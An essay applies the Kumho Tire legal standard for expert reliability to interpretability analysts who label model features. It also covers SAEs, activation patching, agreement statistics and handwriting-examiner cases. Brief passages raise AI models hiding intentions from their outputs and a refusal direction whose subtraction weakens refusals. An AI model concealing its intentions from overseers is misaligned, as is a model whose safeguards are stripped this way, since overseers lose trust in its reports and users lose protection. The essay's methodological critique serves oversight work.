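# Interpretability as skilled judgment: the Kumho Tire test applied to experts who read AI models

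## What interpretability analysts do, and what the law asks of experts

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, rather than just its outputs. Its practitioners identify parts of a model's internal activity and describe what each part does. Some of this work is measurement, and the rest is trained judgment, more like a radiologist's reading of a scan. Courts have long had to decide when to admit testimony based on such judgment. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that experts who rely on technical skill or experience must show that their opinions are reliable, just as scientists must. It is fair to ask the same of an interpretability analyst, meaning whoever draws the interpretive conclusion, whether a person or a language model.

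Models need interpreting because nobody writes their inner workings. Developers design a training process, which produces the capabilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases, developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), gives each token a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the lists to compute something that it adds to them. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. They depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one text to the next.

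The simplest thing an analyst could hope to find is a single unit, or neuron, with a single meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron for the word "blue". Its activation would be large whenever the word appears and close to zero otherwise, and raising or lowering it by hand would push the model's output toward or away from blue things. Individual neurons often fail this test because they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a unit or direction (a particular mixture of many neurons) in the model's internal activity that they take to stand for one concept or pattern. In a well-known case, researchers found a direction for refusal. Adding it to the activations makes a model more likely to decline a request, and subtracting it makes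 the model less likely to do so. Barez and colleagues caution that finding one such direction does not show that it is the only place where the model represents refusal, or the whole of how it does so.

The usual explanation for this mixing of concepts is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a model stores more features than it has numbers to store them in by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. The hypothesis remains unproven for large language models, but it gave researchers a reason to build the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

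An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes in an activation and computes how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the activation from those strengths. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. For example, suppose an activation is two numbers, (1.6, 1.2), and the available directions are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6). The activation equals both 1.6A + 1.2B and 2C, and training favors 2C because it needs only one active feature. The arithmetic doesn't determine what C means, so an analyst reads the texts on which C is most active, looks for what they have in common, and writes a short description called a label.

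The list of features an analyst works from depends on choices that someone else made. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in a chat format had one. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) found that how cleanly features separate depends on choices in the SAE's architecture that may look incidental, and it recommends more caution in interpreting any single feature. SAEs also reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly, and an analyst's labels cannot cover what the reconstruction leaves out. In a 2024 experiment that Sharkey and colleagues describe, researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million features, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

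### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a set of connected model components, such as features or neurons, that researchers credit with one behavior. The standard small example involves attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Suppose "Captain Okafor" appears in a story, and the word "Captain" appears again a page later. Many models will predict "Okafor" as the next word. In the circuit researchers propose, one head records at each position which word came just before it. Another head, working at the second "Captain", locates a position whose recorded predecessor was "Captain", which is where "Okafor" appears, and copies "Okafor" forward. Researchers call this pair of heads an induction circuit.

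Such a story needs a test, commonly activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run to see how the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "the capital of France is" and overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. If the answer shifts from Paris toward Rome, that component matters to the difference between the two prompts. The experiment gives no information about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer has to be a city. Patching is therefore a clean measurement, but its meaning depends on which pair of prompts the researcher chooses.

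A circuit in this sense covers a behavior across many prompts, while an attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. In an invented example, the graph for "the capital of France is" might contain a feature labeled "France" and another labeled "capital cities", with arrows from both to a feature that raises the probability of "Paris", and an arrow from that feature to the output. The weight on each arrow estimates how much one feature contributed to the next. Real graphs are far more crowded, and someone has to decide which nodes to drop and which to group before the graph is readable. Interpreting the graph also depends on the labels being accurate. If the feature labeled "capital cities" actually represents place names in general, the interpretation could be wrong even if the arrows are correct.

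### Three tasks, and what rests on them

Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of work into decomposing the network, describing what the components do, and validating the descriptions. Describing requires the most judgment. It consists of labeling features, interpreting circuits, and having language models write the explanations that people used to write. When language models write them, one model, the explainer, labels a feature, and another, the scorer, grades how well the label predicts the feature's activity.

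A wrong label in an exploratory paper does little harm, since the next researcher can correct it, but the harm can be greater if a developer cites the label as evidence that a model is safe. For example, a developer might report that it searched a new model for features related to deception, monitored them during a set of risky tasks, and found that they stayed inactive. That would be reassuring if the features labeled "deception" track deception and no other part of the model serves the same function. Analysts must use interpretive judgment to decide whether both conditions hold.

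The mistake would also be hard to catch by other means. Barez and colleagues list the situations in which evidence from inside a model is most needed. These include finding intentions that the outputs hide and verifying that a model lacks some capability, since tests of behavior can only confirm that a capability is present. In these same situations, an outsider has little behavioral evidence to check the analyst's interpretation against.

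Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that several convincing readings of models later turned out to be false. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a loop in which people read too much into SAE features, weak validation lets strong claims through, and those claims then shape the next dataset. This doesn't show that most labels are wrong, but it does mean that a label's plausibility is poor evidence that it is right, and that other evidence is needed.

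### Rule 702 and the judge as gatekeeper

American courts face a similar problem when experts testify, since jurors often cannot tell a sound technical opinion from an unsound one. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 makes the trial judge a gatekeeper, who screens contested expert opinions before the jury hears them. Under the rule (U.S. Code, *Rule 702*, 2023), the side offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion applies those methods reliably to the case. For most of the twentieth century, courts mostly asked whether a method was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court replaced that test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over whether an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects. The National Academies'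 *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) lists the factors the Court gave judges instead: whether the technique has been or can be tested; whether it has been peer reviewed and published; its known or potential error rate, and the standards that control its use; and how far the relevant scientific community accepts it. The list is flexible, and no single factor is decisive.

A court can admit an expert's testimony without proof that the expert is right. If two experts contradict each other but both reached their opinions by reliable means, the judge may admit both and let the jury choose between them. Credentials alone are not enough, however. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code, a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, why that experience is a sufficient basis for it, and how the witness applied the experience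 reliably to the facts.

The notes give an example that is close to labeling a feature. A law enforcement agent listens to recorded conversations and testifies about what the speakers' code words mean. The principle is that people in the drug trade regularly use code words to hide what they are doing, and the method is to apply long experience to the conversations. Like the feature analyst, the agent infers a hidden meaning from the contexts in which a signal appears. But an agent who misreads a code word may learn of the mistake when a search finds flour instead of drugs, while an analyst who mislabels a feature can go years without finding out unless somebody builds a test that would reveal the error.

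Rule 702 binds federal judges and does not require AI developers to meet its standard before publishing a safety claim. Outside the courtroom, it is useful as a set of questions that lawyers have already tried out on many other kinds of expert.

### Craft judgment and written method

Some expert conclusions follow from a procedure that anyone with the instructions could repeat, while others are craft judgments, whose last step rests on trained perception rather than a written rule. Most real work falls somewhere between. PCAST, the council of science advisers to President Obama, drew a similar line in a 2016 report on forensic science. It called a method objective if its procedures are defined in enough standardized and quantifiable detail that a machine, or a person using little or no judgment, could carry them out. It called a method subjective if key procedures involve significant human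 judgment, for example about which marks in a pattern to compare or how similar they must be to count as a match.

DNA analysis shows that reliance on expert judgment is a matter of degree, because it varies even within a single field. PCAST found that when a sample comes from one person, the laboratory protocol is precise and interpretation takes little or no judgment. When a sample is a mixture from an unknown number of people, the laboratory work is much the same, but examiners have to interpret a profile in which several people's DNA overlaps, and early approaches left much of that interpretation to their discretion.

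Interpretability work also ranges from method to craft. Running a patching experiment is close to pure method once someone has fixed the prompts, the component and the measure of success, but deciding that the result reveals "the part of the model that looks up capitals" is craft. A language model that writes labels is hard to classify under the council's definition. The procedure is automatic, and anyone with the same model and prompt can rerun it, yet no written rule states why a given twenty text fragments should be labeled "legal disclaimers" and not "formal English". The model is making a judgment that a trained person used to make, and automating a craft judgment does not by itself turn it into a method.

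The distinction determines what kind of evidence can establish reliability. An outsider can check a method one step at a time if each step is explicit, but cannot inspect a decisive step that happens in somebody's head. In an addendum to its report, PCAST said that the only way to establish the validity of a subjective comparison method is to test how often examiners get the right answer.

### Consistency, accuracy and how to measure agreement

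The word "reliability" is confusing because it has different meanings in science and in law. In many scientific papers it means that analysts agree with one another, or that one analyst gives the same answer on a second look, which is more clearly called consistency. Accuracy is agreement with a truth that someone knows independently of the analyst. Courts call an opinion reliable when it is well enough grounded to rely on. Berger (2011), in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, notes that commentators have faulted the Supreme Court for using "reliability" for what scientists call validity, and that the Court chose the word knowingly.

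Consistent labels can still be wrong. Suppose two analysts look at the same twenty passages, all in French, and both label the feature "French text". If the feature also responds to Spanish and Italian, both analysts are wrong, and a third analyst given the same passages would probably make the same mistake. Similarly, if a language model returns the same label on every run, that doesn't show whether the label is correct.

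Disagreement between analysts does, however, set a minimum for their error rate. On a yes-or-no question with a true answer, exactly one of two analysts is wrong each time they disagree. If they disagree on 30 of 100 features, they have made at least 30 errors in 200 judgments, so their average error rate is at least 15%. It could be much higher, since they may both be wrong on features where they agree. Agreement studies can therefore show that a method is bad more easily than they can confirm that it is good.

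Even raw agreement can mislead, because people who answer at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Say two analysts each sort 100 features into those relevant to safety and those not, with these results:

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant |
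|---|---:|---:|
| A: relevant | 2 | 5 |
| A: not relevant | 5 | 88 |

The two analysts agree on 90 of 100 features, but each calls only 7% of features relevant. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, both would have said "relevant" 0.07 × 0.07 of the time and "not relevant" 0.93 × 0.93 of the time, for a chance agreement of about 0.87. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. It is so low because, as the table shows, both analysts flagged only two of the 12 features that at least one of them flagged. Had each analyst called half the features relevant, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. The categories that matter in safety work are rare, so a bare agreement percentage deserves suspicion there.

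Kappa requires fixed categories, which free-text labels lack. Before computing it, someone has to make a further judgment about whether labels such as "legal disclaimers" and "formal English" count as the same answer.

For numerical scores, such as a rating from 1 to 10 of how well a label fits its feature, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items scored. If real differences between features contribute a variance of 4, and disagreement and noise among the raters contribute 1, the ICC is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Suppose the same raters, with the same disagreement and noise, score features that are nearly all equally well labeled, so that real differences contribute only 0.25. The ICC falls to 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. A published ICC therefore depends on both the raters and the features they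 scored, and it may not hold for a different set of features.

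## What the Supreme Court decided about the tire expert

The expert in the US Supreme Court case *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) was Dennis Carlson, an engineer who diagnosed failed tires by sight and touch. In July 1993 a rear tire burst on a minivan that Patrick Carmichael was driving. One passenger died and others suffered severe injuries. The survivors and the dead passenger's representative sued the tire's maker and its distributor. Their case depended heavily on Carlson, who was ready to testify that a defect in manufacture or design had caused the blowout.

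The tire dated from 1988, and the Carmichaels had driven about 7,000 miles on it since buying the van used. Its tread was 11/32 of an inch deep when new, but by the time of the accident it had worn down to 3/32 in some places and to nothing in others. The tire also had at least two inadequately repaired punctures.

### How Carlson reached his conclusion

A steel-belted tire has an inner body of corded layers, called the carcass, with steel belts and an outer tread bonded around it. The Supreme Court treated it as undisputed that the tread of the Carmichaels' tire had separated from the carcass, causing the blowout. It also accepted for the purposes of the case that a carcass should stay bonded to the tread for a significant time after the tread depth has worn away, so wear alone did not explain the failure.

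The main suspects were a defect and a form of misuse called overdeflection, which means driving with too little air in the tire or too much weight on it. Overdeflection generates heat, and heat can undo the bond between tread and carcass. Carlson decided between the two by elimination. An overdeflected tire, he said, should show some of these signs:

- more tread wear on the shoulders (the outer edges) than along the center;
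- a groove where the beads, the wire loops at the tire's inner edge, have pressed too hard against the wheel;
- deteriorated sidewalls, for example discolored ones;
- marks on the rim flange, the lip of the wheel that rests against the tire.

If he found fewer than two of the four, and had no reason to suspect a rarer cause, he concluded that the tire was defective.

Carlson conceded that the Carmichaels' tire showed all four signs to a limited degree, but he judged none of them significant. The extra shoulder wear, for instance, appeared mainly on one side, and he expected overdeflection to wear both shoulders equally. He therefore counted fewer than two signs of abuse, ruled out the punctures as a cause, and blamed a defect.

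The result of Carlson's test depended on his craft judgment, although its threshold of two signs makes it look like a written method that an outsider could repeat. Only "significant" signs counted, and he had no written rule for deciding which signs were significant. An inspector who counted every visible sign would have found all four on the same tire and could not have used the test to infer a defect.

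### Through the lower courts

The trial judge in Alabama excluded Carlson's testimony in 1996. He found that all the *Daubert* factors counted against Carlson and ended the case without a trial. The plaintiffs had argued that the testimony was exempt from *Daubert* because it was technical, an argument the judge called "specious", according to *Deflating Daubert* (Edmond, 2000). They then asked him to reconsider, saying that he had applied the factors too rigidly. He agreed that the factors were only illustrative, that other considerations could favor an expert, and that experts may widely accept visual inspection for some purposes. He still excluded Carlson, mainly because he found too little sign that Carlson's way of analyzing what he saw was reliable.

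The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed the trial judge in 1997. It read *Daubert* as covering only experts who apply scientific principles, not those who rely on "skill- or experience-based observation". It put Carlson in the second group, so it held that the judge had made a legal error by applying *Daubert* at all. It sent the case back for the judge to reconsider the testimony under Rule 702 without *Daubert*, but did not endorse Carlson's method.

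An exemption like this rewards vagueness, because an engineer can avoid scrutiny by crediting a trained eye instead of spelling out a testable theory. The committee notes in the U.S. Code quote a different appeals court, which said in 1997 that it "seems exactly backwards" for experts to escape screening by saying they followed no particular method.

### One standard for all experts

The US Supreme Court reversed the Eleventh Circuit on March 23, 1999. All nine justices agreed that the judge's duty to screen for reliability covers every kind of expert. Justice Breyer, who wrote the opinion, gave three reasons.

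Breyer's first reason was the wording of Rule 702, which refers to "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge" and draws no relevant distinction among them. In *Daubert* the Court had already tied the standard of reliability to the word "knowledge", not to the adjectives before it. His second reason was that experts, unlike ordinary witnesses, may give opinions about things they never observed, on the assumption that those opinions have a reliable basis in the knowledge and experience of their discipline. The rules give that freedom to engineers as well as chemists, so judges need to check the assumption for both. His third reason was that judges could not, in practice, run a system that depended on where science ends, because engineering rests on science, science depends on observation and well-built machinery, and no clear line separates them.

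The practical reason also applies to interpretability. People can argue about whether the field is a science, a branch of engineering or a craft, but under *Kumho* an analyst would have to show that a conclusion is reliable whichever it is.

Experts can meet the same standard with different kinds of evidence. The Court said that a trial judge should use the *Daubert* factors where they are reasonable measures of reliability, and it refused to rule them in or out for whole classes of expert. A sound scientific claim may lack peer review because no scientist had been interested in that application before. But it can make sense to ask how often an engineer's experience-based method has given wrong results.

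Breyer's example of an expert who relies purely on experience was a perfume tester who can tell 140 odors apart at a sniff. He wrote that even then it may be useful to ask whether the tester's preparation is of a kind that others in the field would recognize as acceptable. The opinion does not mention that such a tester is easy to check. Anyone can set out 140 unmarked vials and count the mistakes, without understanding how the tester tells the odors apart. Checking Carlson the same way would require a collection of failed tires whose histories were already known.

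Breyer also wrote that acceptance by colleagues does not show that testimony is reliable "where the discipline itself lacks reliability", and he gave astrology and necromancy as examples. But he said the purpose of the judge's screening is to ensure that an expert brings to the courtroom "the same level of intellectual rigor" as experts in the relevant field bring to their ordinary work, so the expert is still compared with colleagues.

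Trial judges have wide latitude both in how they assess reliability and in what they conclude, and appeals courts may overturn them only for abuse of discretion. Justice Scalia, joined by Justices O'Connor and Thomas, warned that this discretion does not allow judges to abandon the screening or do it badly. He wrote that the *Daubert* factors "are not holy writ", but that ignoring one of them may be unreasonable in a particular case.

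### What sank Carlson

The US Supreme Court's doubts were about how Carlson had analyzed this particular tire. Nobody doubted his credentials, which included a master's degree in mechanical engineering, ten years at Michelin, and testimony in other tire cases. The plaintiffs pointed out that other experts also inspect tires by eye and hand, and the Court agreed that qualified people can often identify tire abuse that way.

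Carlson's conclusion depended on judging whether small differences in wear between the tire's shoulder and center meant abuse. Yet when lawyers asked whether the tire had traveled more than 10,000, 20,000 or even 50,000 miles, he could not say. The Court thought the trial judge could reasonably doubt an inspection method that was precise enough to interpret those small differences but not to estimate mileage even roughly. This argument is suggestive but falls short of proof, because a person might be good at comparing wear and bad at estimating distance. An inspector who estimates mileage has to know how fast the tread wore, while one who compares shoulder and center needs only the tire itself. But Carlson's side had to show that he had the first skill despite lacking the second, and it had no test results to offer.

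He also testified that most tires have some bead groove, and that he would ideally "look at a lot of" similar tires to know whether a suspicious groove meant anything, but he had not looked at many. When lawyers asked how he could tell an overdeflected tire from one that only looked overdeflected, he repeatedly answered that his analysis was subjective.

Carlson had also changed his account of his reasoning. Before his first deposition (questioning under oath before trial), he had signed a report saying that nobody had overloaded or underinflated the tire. He cited the normal marks on the rim flange and didn't mention a two-of-four test. The report put the remaining tread at 3/32 of an inch, but the opposing expert measured depths from 0.5/32 to 4/32, with more wear along both shoulders than along the center. Carlson had dismissed the shoulder wear because it was mostly on one side. If the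 measurements were right, his reason for dismissing this sign of abuse was wrong by his own criteria. He had based his initial conclusions on photographs and first saw the tire itself for a few hours on the morning of the deposition.

Nothing in the record showed that other tire experts used Carlson's two-of-four test, or normally drew distinctions as fine as his about the symmetry of shoulder wear. Although tire testing is common, nobody cited an article that validated his approach. The Court added that no one had argued that Carlson, if he still worked for Michelin, would have told his employer that a similar tire was defective on the same grounds. The only remaining support was his own assurance that the method was accurate. The Court quoted a 1997 decision to say that judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's "ipse dixit", an assertion that rests on the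 speaker's authority alone.

The Court decided only that the trial judge had acted within his discretion in excluding Carlson's testimony, so Carlson may still have been right about the tire. Justice Stevens agreed with the general standard but thought the Court should have left it to the appeals court to study the record on Carlson, since the justices had not agreed to hear that question.

An interpretability analyst could have some of the same weaknesses. Suppose an analyst reads the twenty passages on which a feature is most active and labels it "deception" rather than "fiction in which characters lie". The distinction is fine, so it is fair to ask how many similar features the analyst has examined and what would have made the other label correct. If the analyst gives one reason for the label in their notes and another in the published paper, they should also explain the discrepancy.

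### Reliability for the task at hand

The plaintiffs wanted the courts to ask whether visual inspection is a reliable way to examine tires. Breyer answered that the question was whether this expert could reliably determine why this tire failed. In *Kumho Tire and Expert Reliability*, a 2003 law review article, Denbeaux and Risinger argue that this is the most important part of the decision and that it applies to scientists as much as to other experts. On their reading, a court must judge expertise for the task at hand, which is the particular question the expert answers in the case, rather than assess the expert's field in general.

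The wording of the opinion supports them, but it leaves open how narrowly to describe the task. If the description includes every detail of the case, such as the exact number of bad repairs, no study will ever cover it. Denbeaux and Risinger suggest a description narrow enough that nobody can borrow evidence from other parts of the field, but broad enough to apply to similar cases. For Carlson, the question becomes whether his two-of-four test, combined with his sense of which signs are significant, reliably finds a manufacturing defect in a very old and very worn tire, and success with newer tires would not settle it.

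Bite-mark cases show what happens when courts describe the expert's task too broadly. In 1975 a California court admitted testimony that matched a bite mark to a person's teeth. The mark was unusually clear and the teeth were distinctive, but the court conceded that there was no established science of bite-mark identification. Later courts cited the case as authority for bite-mark evidence in general, including much less clear marks. Something similar could happen with AI models if a researcher validated an interpretive technique on a simple behavior in a small model, and others cited that result when applying the technique to deception in a large one.

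Denbeaux and Risinger also separate two claims that Carlson had combined: that his test was a sound method, and that he had the skill to tell which signs were significant. They compare him to a cook whose recipes call for "a significant amount" of certain ingredients. Good meals might come from the recipe or from the cook's skill, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Similarly, a good result with a labeled feature could reflect the labeling instructions or the particular person or language model that followed them, so a test of one analyst may not apply to another.

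Neither an expert's own confidence nor the shared confidence of a profession is enough to justify trusting a skill like Carlson's. Denbeaux and Risinger propose an "astrology test", under which a court must not accept any grounds for belief that astrologers could plausibly offer too. Astrologers have experience, publications, professional bodies and colleagues who agree with them, so none of those is enough on its own.

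An expert's skill can be shown by a proper scientific test or by practical success, but practical success counts only where most judgments turn out to be unmistakably right or wrong and mistakes carry a penalty that is hard to escape. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex work under such conditions, so a court might trust them even if they cannot explain what they see. But nothing in Carlson's ordinary work would reveal whether a tire he had judged really left the factory with a defect, so ten more years of experience would not necessarily have made him more accurate. The two authors conclude that without such feedback, only testing can justify belief, and nobody had tested either Carlson or his method. In principle, researchers could do so by running tires to failure on instrumented machines and recording which original defects leave recognizable traces.

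Any test of experts must also resemble their real work. Experts who know which finding their client wants tend to reach it, so those who score well in a neutral exercise may be less accurate in a lawsuit. Good scores also show little if untrained people do equally well.

The Kumho Tire opinion makes reliability specific to the task, but Denbeaux and Risinger added the requirement of feedback or testing themselves. The committee that amended Rule 702 in 2000 was less strict. It wrote that in certain fields experience is the main or only basis for a great deal of reliable testimony. One of its examples was a handwriting examiner, whose profession Denbeaux and Risinger place among those that rarely learn of their mistakes. The disagreement matters for interpretability because analysts who label features seldom get clear feedback either. The field's senior researchers may already qualify if long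 practice is enough, but if people learn from practice only when they can see their errors, seniority is little evidence that these researchers' labels are right.

### How much to defer to the field

Edmond argues that *Kumho* brought back the reliance on general acceptance that *Daubert* was supposed to end. Because the Court said that no list of criteria fits every expert, judges have to choose criteria for each one, and they usually take them from the expert's own field. The Court's demand for the rigor of "the relevant field" makes this almost explicit. Edmond objects that the Court used "reliability" as if its meaning were fixed, when in practice it depends on how much acceptance a judge requires, and from whom.

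Edmond also thinks the result was unfair to the plaintiffs. The defense's engineer, Dodson, also relied on visual inspection and reached a different conclusion. Carlson's testimony was excluded partly because nobody had tested his method, although the industry seems to have usually diagnosed failed tires by visual inspection rather than testing. But the unfairness is less clear because, as Edmond acknowledges in a note, Carlson used a special method that Dodson did not accept, and this was the method the Court found unsupported. Edmond is more persuasive when he argues that manufacturers are often best placed to run the experiments, so a strict demand for testing tends to help defendants. An outside analyst who wants to challenge an AI developer's reading of its own model could face the same problem, since the developer controls access to the model's activations.

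The astrology remark is the obvious reply to Edmond. If acceptance within a discipline counts for nothing when the discipline is unreliable, a judge has to look beyond the field. Scalia's concurrence also supports this, because he treated failing to apply a *Daubert* factor, such as testing, as a possible abuse of discretion. But neither the majority nor Scalia explained how a judge would recognize an unreliable discipline. Astrology is an easy example because everyone on the Court already agreed that it was unreliable. Gross and Mnookin, in *Expert Information and Expert Evidence* (2003), observe that beyond the *Daubert* factors, the opinion offers no concrete guidance for experts who are not scientists.

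Their own distinctions help locate the problem. They ask separately whether a field can answer questions of this kind at all, whether the method can give valid answers, and whether this expert is qualified and applied the method competently. Astrology fails on the first question. Tire engineering passes it, and Carlson's trouble began with his method. Deferring to colleagues works tolerably well for catching an expert who departs from a sound field's normal practice, but it cannot show that the field is sound.

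Edmond gives a good example of reasonable deference. In an Australian case about a claim that Noah's Ark lay on a mountain in Turkey, the judge asked a geologist what it would take to disprove the claim. The geologist said one drill hole would be enough, but he had not drilled it. He relied partly on discussions with another scientist who had worked at the site. A paleontologist in the same case saw no need to drill, since in the 1830s most geologists had given up the idea of a worldwide flood. Edmond thinks both men were reasonable to reject the claim without the decisive test, given what was already known in long-established sciences.

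Interpretability is too young a field to give its members that kind of authority. Sharkey and colleagues report that its researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, so an analyst could match the field's usual rigor and still be unreliable. The intellectual-rigor test is more useful here for checking individual analysts. An analyst would fail it by accepting a label for a reassuring safety report on evidence they would reject when trying to fix a fault in the model.

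### Rule 702 after *Kumho*

When the Court decided *Kumho*, Rule 702 did not mention reliability. The 2000 amendment added the requirements of sufficient facts, reliable methods and reliable application. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code, experts outside science should get the same scrutiny as scientists, and a judge must do more than take the expert's word. The more subjective and controversial the expert's inquiry, the committee wrote, the more likely a judge should be to exclude the testimony. It also listed other considerations, including whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations, has drawn an unfounded conclusion from an accepted premise, and is being as careful as in ordinary professional work. The committee did not expect mass exclusions, and it noted that judges had rarely rejected expert testimony after *Daubert*.

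Many judges then failed to apply the new requirements. They let the jury weigh a thin factual basis or a misapplied method, when under the rule these were reasons to exclude the testimony. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) describes how the committee responded. Capra, a law professor, was the committee's reporter and drafted many of its proposals. The effort began in 2016, when Eric Lander, who co-chaired PCAST's study of forensic science, called to ask for standards to keep forensic testimony valid and prevent overstatement.

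The amendment took effect on December 1, 2023, and made two main changes. It added to the text the burden of proof that the side offering the expert must meet. It also changed the last requirement from the expert having "reliably applied" the methods to the expert's opinion being one that "reflects a reliable application" of them. The new wording directs the judge's attention to the conclusion itself, because an expert may follow a decent method correctly and then claim more than the method can support.

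Capra had wanted an explicit ban on overstatement. He gave the committee a digest of reported federal criminal cases, in about a quarter of which forensic experts had overstated their conclusions. The Justice Department opposed the ban, and some members feared endless quarrels over words such as "definitely". The committee rejected both the ban and a separate rule for forensic experts. It compromised on the new wording, which allowed it to attach a note on forensic testimony. In the note, the committee advises experts whose methods are subjective to avoid claiming absolute certainty. It also says that the judge should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate, based where appropriate on studies of how often the method gives accurate results.

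Gross and Mnookin had similarly written twenty years earlier that an expert's conclusion is often unreliable because the expert states it with more confidence than the evidence warrants, and that more cautious wording would make it acceptable. The same is true of feature labels. "Active on many passages in which someone lies" may be well supported by the examples an analyst has read, but "the model's representation of deception" is a much stronger claim.

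The decision, its critics and the amended rule suggest seven questions to ask of any craft judgment:

1. What exactly is the task at hand, and does the evidence of skill come from that task or from an easier one?
2. Which steps follow a written rule, which depend on the analyst's trained perception, and what supports each?
3. In ordinary practice, do analysts find out when they are wrong, and do mistakes cost them anything?
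4. How have the analyst and the method performed on known-answer tests (cases whose right answer the organizers know and the analysts do not), under conditions close to those of real work?
5. Can the method resolve differences as fine as the conclusion requires, and has the analyst seen enough comparison cases to know what is normal?
6. Would other competent analysts reach the conclusion in this way, and would this analyst give the same answer, for the same reasons, if nobody were hoping for a particular result?
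7. Is the conclusion worded with no more confidence than the answers to the other questions support?

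## How courts and researchers tested handwriting and fingerprint experts

Handwriting and fingerprint examiners judge whether two pieces of writing, or two prints, came from the same person. American courts accepted their opinions for most of the twentieth century, although hardly anyone had measured how often they were right. Long before they wrote about *Kumho*, Denbeaux and Risinger joined the psychologist Michael Saks in looking for studies of handwriting examiners' accuracy, and they found almost none. In *Exorcism of Ignorance as a Proxy for Rational Knowledge* (1989), the three compared the field to folk medicine, which may sometimes work although nobody has verified when. Four years later, *Daubert* gave defense lawyers a way to raise the question of accuracy in court.

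### A harbor pilot's kind of skill

The US government accused Roberta and Eileen Starzecpyzel of stealing more than 100 works of art from Roberta's aunt, Ethel Brownstone, and selling them through auction houses. A document examiner, Gus Lesnevich, had compared 224 of the aunt's genuine signatures with those on two disputed documents and concluded that she had not signed either one. In *United States v. Starzecpyzel* (1995), Judge McKenna held a three-day hearing on whether document examiners could do what they claimed.

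Nobody signs their name the same way twice, so an examiner has to separate one person's normal variation from the differences that reveal a second writer. McKenna asked the government's witness, a senior official of the board that certifies examiners, how they did this. If a writer's small L always slanted between 8 and 12 degrees to the right, would a slant of 14 degrees point to someone else, or would it take 17 or 19? The witness answered that examiners had no numerical standard. They also relied on training and experience to decide how many samples were enough and which differences were significant, much as Carlson did with tires.

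There was little evidence that examiners were accurate. Saks, testifying for the defense, said that in one study examiners were right 52% of the time and laypeople 50%. McKenna concluded that the field would fail under *Daubert* because its error rate was unknown, its journals published little criticism, and most people who accepted its methods earned a living from them.

McKenna admitted the testimony anyway. He reasoned that *Daubert* governed only scientific experts and that handwriting examiners had a practical skill, like a harbor pilot who has steered through the same waterway for years and isn't expected to publish papers or explain fluid dynamics. He divided the examiner's work into two stages. In the first, the examiner points out similarities and differences, which jurors can check for themselves. Lesnevich had reported, for instance, that the capital E leaned to the right in 219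 of the 224 genuine signatures. In the second, the examiner combines these observations into an opinion on whether the signature is genuine, which jurors can't readily check. McKenna considered admitting only the first stage but allowed both, partly because the defense had not shown that examiners were bad at the second. He drafted an instruction telling jurors that examiners were more like artisans than scientists, and he considered barring the examiners' nine-level scale of certainty because nobody had shown that their judgments were that precise.

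The comparison between examiners and harbor pilots is weak because pilots become good by learning of their mistakes, and examiners often don't learn of theirs. A pilot who misjudges a channel runs aground, usually soon afterward and in front of witnesses. An examiner can wrongly call a signature forged, send off the report and start the next case without finding out. Even a guilty verdict is little evidence that the examiner was right, because the jury may have convicted on other evidence, or because it believed the examiner. Many examiners don't even learn the verdict. Stephen Meagher, an FBI fingerprint specialist who had testified in some sixty trials or more, told Judge Pollak in *United States v. Llera Plaza* (2002) that he often had no occasion to learn how they ended. Denbeaux and Risinger's objection to relying on Carlson's experience therefore applies to these examiners too.

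### Describing similarities without naming the writer

*Kumho* ended the exemption for practical skills, but courts kept using McKenna's two stages as the basis for a compromise. Less than three months after the decision, in *United States v. Hines* (1999), Judge Gertner let an FBI examiner, Diana Harrison, describe to the jury the similarities between Hines's handwriting and a bank robber's note, but did not let her say that he had written the note. Gertner observed that nobody had shown her how often Harrison had been right or wrong.

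Denbeaux, testifying for the defense, compared Harrison's task to a police show-up, in which a witness sees one suspect and says yes or no. In a lineup, the witness has to pick the suspect from a group of similar-looking people, and a wrong choice shows that the witness's memory is bad. Harrison might have reached a different answer if she had received samples from several people with similar handwriting. Gertner conceded that the line between testimony about similarities and testimony about authorship might be hard to enforce at trial.

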